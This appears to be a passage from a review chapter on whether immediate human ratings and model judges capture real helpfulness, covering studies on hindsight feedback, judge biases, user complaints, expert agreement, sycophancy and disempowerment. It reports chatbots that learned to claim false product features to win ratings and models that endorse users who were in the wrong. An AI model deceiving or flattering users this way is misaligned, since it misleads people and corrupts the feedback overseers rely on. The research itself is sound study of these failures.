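If people misjudge responses because they can't see the consequences, one remedy is to ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that gave shopping advice. A customer who rates the advice before her purchase arrives is partly rating her own forecast. In simplified form, her immediate and later valuations are

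$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, such as whether a television has the resolution she wants, and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for her. Her beliefs $b$ depend on $z$, her state of mind after the conversation. The chatbot can raise her immediate valuation by finding her a better television or by convincing her that a bad one is good. In her hindsight valuation, the situation comes from a source $P$ that the chatbot's claims don't affect, so persuasion alone can't raise it.

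The delay can be finite. If later consequences are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the benefit at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then waiting $N$ steps leaves an error of at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in the comparison of two chatbots. An immediate rating is the case $N=0$.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback. A larger model simulated the customers. For the hindsight version, it chose which of two chatbots had given better service only after making a purchase and learning whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned each to one of the two versions.

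Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of three products whose features they couldn't see. They asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers scored the benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable product by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

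| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot, trained on immediate feedback, often claimed that products had features they lacked, and people could not check until after they had bought them. On average, it left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would still have had no reason to choose the second chatbot.

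Immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with benefit for that model, but they did for the one trained on hindsight feedback. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about the model as well as about how well people judge. The same kind of rating can be informative about an honest chatbot but not about one that has learned to tell customers what they want to hear.

The experiment made hindsight unusually easy. Participants learned the one fact that mattered within minutes, and they were shopping to meet an assigned requirement, with none of their own money at stake. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may wait years for the outcome, and may never know how much the advice contributed to it.

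Ratings given in hindsight also reflect only the consequences that people discover. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told her that only the $950 model qualified, although one for $770 did too. By the researchers' formula, her purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81. She could still be fully satisfied when it arrived, because the racks were adjustable and she didn't know about the cheaper model.

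## What model judges detect and what they miss

Premise 4 of the substitution argument is that a model judge reproduces the relevant human verdict. The judges in GAUGE did this for satisfaction scores, but high agreement doesn't show what a judge responds to. A judge may agree with people because it detects the errors they notice, or because both usually prefer long, tidy responses.

### Position, length and self-preference

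A reward model simply picks the response with the higher score. For a prompted language model, Buyl and colleagues insert the prompt $x$ and both responses, $y_0$ and $y_1$, into a template $T$ that asks which response is better. The verdict is the reply $z$, such as "Response 1", to which the model assigns the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_z \; \pi\big(z \mid T(x, y_0, y_1)\big).$$

When a model judge compares two responses in the same text, swapping their order can change its verdict. This effect, called *position bias*, can't affect a reward model that scores each response separately. In *TASTE* (2026), a test of how well models judge research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton found that swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

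The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%. This removes the lean toward one position but doesn't make the judge better at the task. In *TASTE*, the models that shifted most when the order changed tended to be less accurate even after averaging. Asking once in a random order takes half as many queries and balances the bias over many pairs, but leaves it in each verdict.

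*Length bias* can affect both reward models and prompted judges. PRISM participants gave longer responses higher scores, and a reward model trained on such scores will tend to favour longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing.

In 2024 the developers of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that relies on a model judge, introduced *length-controlled* scoring. In simplified form, they fitted the judge's verdicts to

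$$\ln \frac{P(\text{X wins})}{P(\text{Y wins})} = \theta + \beta d,$$

where $d$ is how much longer X's response is, $\beta$ is the judge's pull toward length, and $\theta$ is whatever advantage X has left. They then calculated X's win rate as if $d$ were zero. Suppose X's responses are typically one unit longer and X wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.6, then $\theta$ is about −0.2, and X's length-controlled win rate is only 45%.

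This correction suits a leaderboard, where only the average matters. It can't show which individual verdicts depended on length, and it lowers the score of a system whose responses are longer because they contain more useful information. The more recent studies in this section deal with bias mainly by swapping or randomising the order of the responses and checking some of the verdicts against people's.

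*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, or model-written text in general. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared human feedback on 12 practice essays with feedback from a system built on Google's Gemma 3. Two of the researchers chose the better feedback on five criteria, such as relevance and overall helpfulness. They agreed with an average kappa of 0.58, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the same pairs, and its average kappa with the settled verdicts was 0.14. Jordan and colleagues conclude that language models prefer feedback written by language models.

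The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. On two of the five criteria the judge's kappa was zero, apparently because the judge chose the model's feedback every time. Kappa is always zero when one rater never varies, however often people agree with that rater. Kappa averaged 0.23 on the other three criteria. The model's feedback was also longer, averaging 238 words against 198 for the human feedback, so the judge may have been responding to length rather than authorship.

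### When principles conflict

A model judge and a person can detect the same things about two responses and still weigh them differently. Buyl and colleagues studied this with two public, safety-focused datasets of human preference labels, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair, if either, better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech".

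In about 15–20% of response pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. For these pairs, the researchers counted how often an annotator's choice agreed with one principle over another. They used the counts to rank the principles for each annotator, much as Arena ranks models. They then compared two annotators' rankings by the share of principle pairs that the annotators put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, unrelated ones about 50% and reversed ones 100%.

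| Difference from the main human labels | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models trained on the same dataset | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| People asked which response is more helpful | – | 26% |
| People asked which response is safer | – | 32% |

In the human labels for HH-RLHF, the highest priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The three prompted models mostly gave the highest priority to supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. The reward models came closer to the human ranking, as expected, since they were trained on the same kind of labels.

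In the last two rows, asking people a narrower question changed their ranking about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o did. People and prompted models may therefore disagree partly because they interpret "better" differently, and clearer instructions could reduce that part of the disagreement.

Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs where no principles conflicted and at least one favoured a response. Human labels went against the principles in 28.9% of these cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The figures were 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and below 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result means little, since the researchers had also used GPT-4o to determine which response each principle favoured. They call the human departures arbitrary, but some may be cases where GPT-4o misapplied a principle or where the annotator cared about something the 21 principles didn't cover.

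### A dispute over feedback in conversations

Users often tell a chatbot what was wrong with its response. They repeat the request, correct an error, say the answer is wrong or ask if the chatbot is sure. These remarks could be valuable for training because they come from the person who needed the response, who often says what to change.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections turn by turn and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of this feedback was negative. Praise could be misleading, since some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

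They then took 1,000 exchanges in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each original request, one from the request alone and one after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. A reward model preferred the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time when it scored both answers against the original request alone. When the researchers also showed the reward model the complaint, the figure rose to 48%.

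The failure of premise 2 partly explains the 19%. A reward model given only a request for a pasta recipe has no information that favours the vegan one. The 48% is harder to explain, because the reward model was given the complaint and still didn't favour the answer written to address it.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on each kind of answer. Training on answers informed by complaints gave higher MT-Bench scores than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it gave lower scores in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers concluded that this kind of feedback is a noisy training signal.

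Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and the judges miss its value. In the earlier comparison, only the answer informed by the complaint was written with access to the old answer. Most of the old answers came from weaker models and may have made the new ones worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed this problem by supplying the old answer for both versions, so only the feedback differed.

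### Repairing corrupted responses

The main experiment used faults that the researchers had planted themselves:

1. They took 500 difficult requests, mainly in coding, maths and logic, with responses from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four corrupted copies of each response. One copy reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one flipped a logical condition.
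2. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual message for each copy, as if from a user, saying how to fix the fault.
3. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the corrupted response twice, once with the message and once without it.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the message and decided whether each revision had fixed the fault.
5. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without the message and chose the better one or declared a tie.

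One example of a missing detail is the final condition in a database command that should delete only inactive accounts. Without it, the command deletes every account. Human checkers confirmed that 92% of a sample of 64 corrupted responses were invalid.

The researchers repeated the revisions and comparisons with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. They used a model to remove complaints that reflected one user's tastes or circumstances, such as the request for vegan pasta, and kept those that should improve the response for anyone if addressed.

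| | Large model, planted faults | Small model, planted faults | Large model, real complaints | Small model, real complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% | 89% | 53% |
| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% | 70% | 26% |
| Judge chose the version with feedback, all cases | 27.2% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge chose the version without feedback, all cases | 37.8% | 34.3% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
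| Cases where only the version with feedback fixed the fault | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge chose the version with feedback in those cases | 54.6% | 80.9% | 34% | 54% |

For the small model and planted faults, the paper's detailed results give slightly different rates, 80.8% with feedback and 49.2% without.

A model fixes more faults when given instructions for fixing them, but being told only that the response was wrong still raised the small model's success rate by about 10 points and the large model's by about 3.

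The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer versions written without feedback, because the large model usually found the planted fault unaided and its revision could then have been better in other ways. The last row of the table excludes those cases. It covers only pairs in which one revision fixed the fault and the other didn't, so the choice should have been easy. Among these pairs, for the large model's revisions of planted faults, the judge chose the faulty version 39.0% of the time and declared a tie in another 6.3%.

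### Why a judge chooses the faulty version

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that models are bad at judging faults they can't fix. A model that doesn't detect a fault when revising a response probably won't detect it when comparing two responses either.

A test of this used planted faults that the small model had fixed only with feedback, so that the right verdict on its two revisions was known. Gemini 3 Flash then judged these revisions. It chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it had itself fixed the fault without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had fixed the fault only with feedback.

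The gap of 15.5 points fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that each model has its own blind spots, because subtle faults are harder for any model both to fix and to judge. A better test would use two models of similar ability that fail to fix different faults, and check whether each judges well on the faults that only the other fails to fix.

Difficulty in finding the fault can't fully explain the judge's accuracy either. For faults that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, it chose the corrected version 54.4% of the time when judging its own revisions and 72.2% when judging the small model's. The comparison is rough because the two sets of faults overlap but aren't identical, but it suggests that the judge's accuracy also depends on what else is in the responses.

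The judge also compared each original response with its corrupted copy, and it chose the original 97–99% of the time. It could therefore detect the faults when almost nothing else differed. The revisions it compared could differ in wording, layout and detail throughout, which made one wrong word easier to miss. The paper's title claims that language models can't detect the signal, which is too strong.

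Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback more often changed only tone, length or formatting. They also took faulty revisions that the large model had made without feedback and had the model revise them again, with or without the message. In 123 cases, only the version with the message fixed the fault, and the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge favours polish over correctness.

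### How reliable are the labels?

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose comparisons were under test, also decided which revisions counted as fixed. The circularity is limited because the model had the user's message for only one of the two tasks. Its decisions about what was fixed agreed well with human annotators' on the planted faults (kappa 0.81), but much less well on the real complaints (kappa 0.24).

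Even on the planted faults, small errors could matter because the important cases are rare. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly failed 3% of the large model's sound revisions without feedback. Then in about 50 of the 205 cases, both revisions would be sound and the judge would have no reason to prefer the one with feedback. If it chose the revision with feedback in 27.2% of these false cases, which is its overall rate, it must have chosen it in about 64% of the true ones. That is better than 54.6% but still poor for a choice between a correct response and a faulty one.

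The figures of 34% and 54% for real complaints are much weaker evidence. The human check covered only 63 usable cases, and since most of the large model's revisions counted as fixed, the low kappa may partly reflect an uneven split between labels. A more basic problem is that users can be wrong. If a user "corrects" a true statement, a revision that adopts the user's error counts as a fix, and a judge that rejects it counts as mistaken. If half of the 215 cases were like this and the judge chose the version with feedback in only 10% of them, it would have to choose that version in 58% of the other half to reach 34% overall.

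For the large model, restricting the analysis to cases that feedback supposedly fixed raised the judge's preference only from 32.5% to 34%. On planted faults, the same restriction doubled it, from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge could barely detect genuine corrections in real conversations, or many of the selected cases weren't genuine corrections. The experiment can't show which is true, and the researchers call their measure an approximation on real data.

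Don-Yehiya and colleagues are therefore right that a judge's preference for responses written without feedback doesn't show that feedback is useless. But they only revised responses and trained no models, so they haven't shown that training on feedback works. A biased judge also doesn't fully explain the earlier training results, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 with the same instructions to score both benchmarks, and training on feedback mostly helped on one and hurt on the other. They suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

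Running the code before and after each revision would avoid most of these problems, at least for programming requests. People would struggle to compare the revisions by reading them. Annotators who tried this in a small comparison by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it very hard to track small details through long technical texts. A developer could also show the judge the user's complaint, which raised the preference for answers informed by feedback from 19% to 48% in a study by Liu and colleagues, though with an older and much smaller judge.

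### Tests against experts

In fields that require specialist training, a model judge has to agree with experts, since agreement with ordinary annotators may not be worth much. How well judges do this varies by field, and in medicine some agree with clinicians more closely than lay raters do.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a model judge on office work. OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The experts spent over an hour on each comparison, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 and measured how well its judgements matched theirs.

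The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two scores, with a loss scored as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because raters who chose among the three outcomes at random would reach 56%. A grader could in principle have reached 85.4% agreement with the experts, so the 70.8% between experts was not a ceiling.

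The grader did worse relative to the experts on work by OpenAI's strongest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to self-preference. Agreement between experts also fell on this work, but by less, so the difficulty of ranking good work alone wouldn't explain the result. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and struggled with sounds other than speech, so the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks. They still recommend human experts for grading.

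*TASTE* tests judgements that are harder to check. It measures how well models predict specialists' opinions of proposals for AI safety research, and nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which were worth doing. Because it doesn't cover chatbot responses, it doesn't show how well models judge what helps a user.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated human accuracy by comparing these verdicts with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

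This comparison avoids the problem in the search assistant study by Chu and colleagues, where discussion made annotators agree with each other but hardly improved their agreement with users. In *TASTE*, discussion alone didn't help overall. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49%. For strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but these percentages are based on only 65 to 76 comparisons.

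Of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60% accuracy. The others, including later releases such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, all scored within the range expected from guessing. So did GPT-4o when it chose between step-by-step plans for trivia questions. With so few pairs, the best of 19 models would have a fair chance of reaching 60% even if all of them were guessing. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

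A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or resources to give a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The 77% for experts and the 60% for models may therefore both understate what they can do with more time and resources.

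Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to the question that each proposal was meant to answer. Both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when two proposals addressed the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had based 42% of their verdicts on how well the proposals answered it. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 pairs.

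## High ratings for advice that experts fault

Software can check a sum or a booking, but it can't check the answers to much of what people ask chatbots. Suppose a man writes that his sister missed his birthday dinner because she has never respected him. A chatbot could comfort him, suggest that she had some other reason, or agree that she doesn't respect him. He may like the last response best, but the conversation doesn't show whether it helped him.

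Researchers usually test premise 3 on requests like this by comparing ratings with expert opinion. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a task score, because experts disagree and may want things for the man that he doesn't want for himself.

### Comfort, another view and agreement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers then measured three kinds of behaviour in the responses.

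*Soothing* means treating the person's feelings as understandable, calming them or affirming their worth. *Reframing* means offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology behind a reaction, or gently questioning the person's moral judgement. *Endorsing* means agreeing with their account of why something happened or who is to blame, or intensifying their emotions. Telling the brother that his hurt makes sense would be soothing, but telling him that his sister clearly doesn't respect him would be endorsing, because it states as fact something the chatbot can't know.

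Two model judges, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scored nearly all of the responses. The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default did. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist did the opposite.

To check the judges, two people from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the responses. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults without clinical training to rate 90 responses, including those 60. Each lay rater read one post and its three responses, so each response received about three lay ratings. The lay raters were not told that a model had written the responses.

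| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average and Qwen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
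| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The figures are kappas that penalise large differences in score more than small ones, except in the last row, which gives intraclass correlations for a single rater.

The experts agreed only moderately on endorsing, and with so few responses their true agreement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The judges agreed more closely with the experts' average than the experts did with each other, though averaging removes some of the experts' random error. The researchers also used Qwen's scores to pick responses with a wide range of endorsement, which makes agreement easier. The lay raters' average matched the experts' average about as well as one expert matched the other. Individual lay raters barely agreed with each other, so random error probably explains much of their difficulty.

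The paper's main finding about lay raters concerns detection. Both experts marked one of the three endorsing behaviours as present in 30 cases, and most lay raters noticed it in only 18 of them (60%). With 30 cases, the true rate could be as low as 42% or as high as 75%. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the rates of false alarms complicate that description:

| | Present, and lay raters said so | Absent, and lay raters said so | Average |
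|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 73% |

Lay raters recognised endorsing about as well as the other behaviours, as measured by the average of the two rates, but they were less inclined to say it was present. Soothing appears in most responses, so a rater who always says yes will rarely miss it.

Lay raters also gave the personas nearly equal scores for helpfulness: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. This doesn't show that raters were indifferent to endorsement, because the personas didn't differ much. Across the full collection, friend responses stated other people's motives or future events as fact 13 percentage points more often than therapist responses. If raters took half a point off for each response that did this, the friend's average would fall by less than 0.07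 relative to the therapist's. The study couldn't rule out a gap that small, since its 90% confidence interval for the friend's lead ran from −0.08 to 0.27. Comparing individual responses with and without endorsement would be a better test.

Despite the paper's title, the lay raters weren't users. They judged responses to other people's posts, and the brother might react differently to a claim about his own sister. He might not notice that a response endorses the claim because he already believes it, or he might notice because he knows something that counts against it. No one measured how the responses affected the people who wrote the posts. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

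### Flattery as a cause of high ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether sycophancy raises ratings and how else it affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model set up to be sycophantic or not.

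Participants then answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower the sycophantic group scored:

| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
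| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply significantly changed how much it swayed their views of the conflict.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so praise may have raised the ratings or criticism may have lowered them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to build. The same uncertainty applies to the other rows of the table, because a disapproving model could have talked people out of a belief that a sycophantic one left alone.

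It is also hard to say who was worse off. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives a standard for who was right, but participants had no real relationship at stake. The relationships in the third experiment were real, but nobody knew who was right, so some participants may have owed no apology and could have benefited from a firmer belief that they were right. The experiment therefore shows that people rate advice about their own conflicts more highly when it agrees with them, but not how often that agreement was mistaken.

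Some of the study's evidence goes beyond participants' stated intentions. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% in the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group. Participants also often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". If they thought the advice was impartial, they weren't knowingly choosing comfort over accuracy.

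Sycophancy is common enough for this to affect ratings outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. Training on users' ratings may reinforce sycophancy, which is one explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

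### Ratings from people using Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern among real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They were interested in *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

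| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The model confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Values | The user regularly asks the model to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

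Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases. A one-level error can also change whether a conversation counts as moderate.

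Severe problems were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential for problems of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions all had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

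Other explanations remain possible. Many of the worrying conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot tend to leave sooner. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious response. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues help here because they show that approval can raise ratings when it is randomly assigned.

In some conversations the harm appeared to have happened already, and ratings depended on its type. The share of thumbs up was still above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted against their values or made a value judgement that wasn't their own. One group of users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

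This difference fits the idea that ratings fall only when people notice the harm, but it also results partly from how the researchers identified cases. They often identified harmful actions and value judgements from expressions of regret, so these users were likely to be less happy. They identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. A user who sent a message against their values and never noticed wouldn't appear in the data.

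Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours disempowering responses, as users appear to. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user might, for example, ask for a moral verdict, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. They then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best response from increasingly large groups. If the reward model favoured disempowering responses, their share among its picks would rise with group size.

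The share of disempowering responses barely changed. On these prompts, the reward model didn't reproduce the preference that the thumbs data suggest, which is good here, but it didn't steer away from disempowering responses either. The model that classified the responses sometimes treated near-identical ones differently, and this inconsistency could have hidden a modest trend.

### Safety advice for abuse survivors

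There is less room to disagree about what counts as good advice when someone asks how to find spyware that a partner has put on her phone than when she wants comfort or a moral judgement. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions like the spyware one from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

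Two researchers checked 268 responses against guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources, and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. All four chatbots sometimes recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on a phone. Many responses also failed to warn that locking an abuser out of an account may provoke them.

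The researchers then recruited 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each rated five responses on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 responses that the experts considered perfect and the rest. Aimee's responses inspired the most confidence, averaging 2.35 out of 3, yet the experts judged 74% of them unsafe, the highest rate of the four.

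The lack of a difference in ratings is weak evidence on its own. Those 22 responses received only about 70 ratings, and because the researchers analysed each chatbot separately, some comparisons relied on just two perfect responses. Participants also agreed little with each other and weren't asked whether the advice was correct. A complete response often has more steps and warnings, so it could be both safer and harder to follow. Prakash and colleagues say that only survivors can judge whether advice is practical, so they left that question out of the expert evaluation.

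The survivors' written comments were more informative than their scores. In them, survivors mentioned the fear of making an abuser angrier 72 times, which was also one of the experts' main concerns. One participant pointed out that getting her own phone plan would be difficult while her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument. But the survivors' ratings didn't identify the responses that handled this danger best.

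### A fault that lay raters could see

Lay raters do much better in Ariel and Laban (2026), *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. The paper is about *goal displacement*, its term for responses that offer warmth in place of practical help. In one example, a user who has just lost a job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good response acknowledges the fear and tells the user to file for unemployment benefit today, while a displaced one tells the user to take time to process the news and talk to friends.

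In the *deletion test*, raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and check whether a complete answer remains. They score displacement from 0 to 3, where 3 means almost nothing is left. The two authors scored 4,134 responses from 18 models this way, without knowing which model wrote each one. Two outside raters, recruited online, then scored 191 of those responses.

The outside raters' average scores for displacement agreed closely with the authors' scores (weighted kappa 0.82). Two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, agreed much less with the outside raters (0.49). Chi and colleagues found roughly the reverse, with model judges closer to the experts than lay raters were.

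The tasks probably explain a lot of the difference. Anyone can see whether a response mentions unemployment benefit, but deciding whether it treats a guess about a sister's motives as fact takes closer reading. Raters using the deletion test also know exactly what to look for. Chi and colleagues gave their lay raters definitions too, but each rater read only one post and its three responses, so they had little practice. Neither study shows that people notice such faults when asked only how helpful a response is.

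Across 15 models, those rated higher by public vote on Arena displaced the goal less often (correlation −0.71). Voters therefore don't seem to reward warmth so strongly that models without substance rise to the top. But the correlation may not reflect votes on advice, because Arena visitors ask about many subjects, and a more capable model may win votes for its code and also give better advice. GPT-4o was among the stronger models on Arena but displaced the goal in 17.0% of the scenarios designed to provoke displacement.

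Sycophancy and displacement are also different faults. In 80 responses to complex questions with little social pressure, human raters found 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, with 3 counted as both. Most of the sycophantic responses still contained practical help, so a user who rates one highly may be right that it helped, even if it also told them what they wanted to hear.

The benchmark also covers the opposite fault, in which a model gives a list of things to do to someone who only wanted comfort. Some models did this, and the worst, Mistral 7B, did so in 41.9% of cases. An expert who always expects practical steps would approve of these responses and be wrong about what the person needed. Ariel and Laban avoid this mistake by scoring each response against the goal in the user's message. They accept that some users may prefer a gentler, less practical reply, and don't try to settle whether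 those users are mistaken.

### The paternalism objection

If the brother wants someone to take his side, a counsellor who marks down a response for doing so is applying a standard he may not share. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, raises the questions of when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. If only the person's own standard counts, the response did help the brother, and some of the disagreement between experts and lay raters isn't evidence against premise 3.

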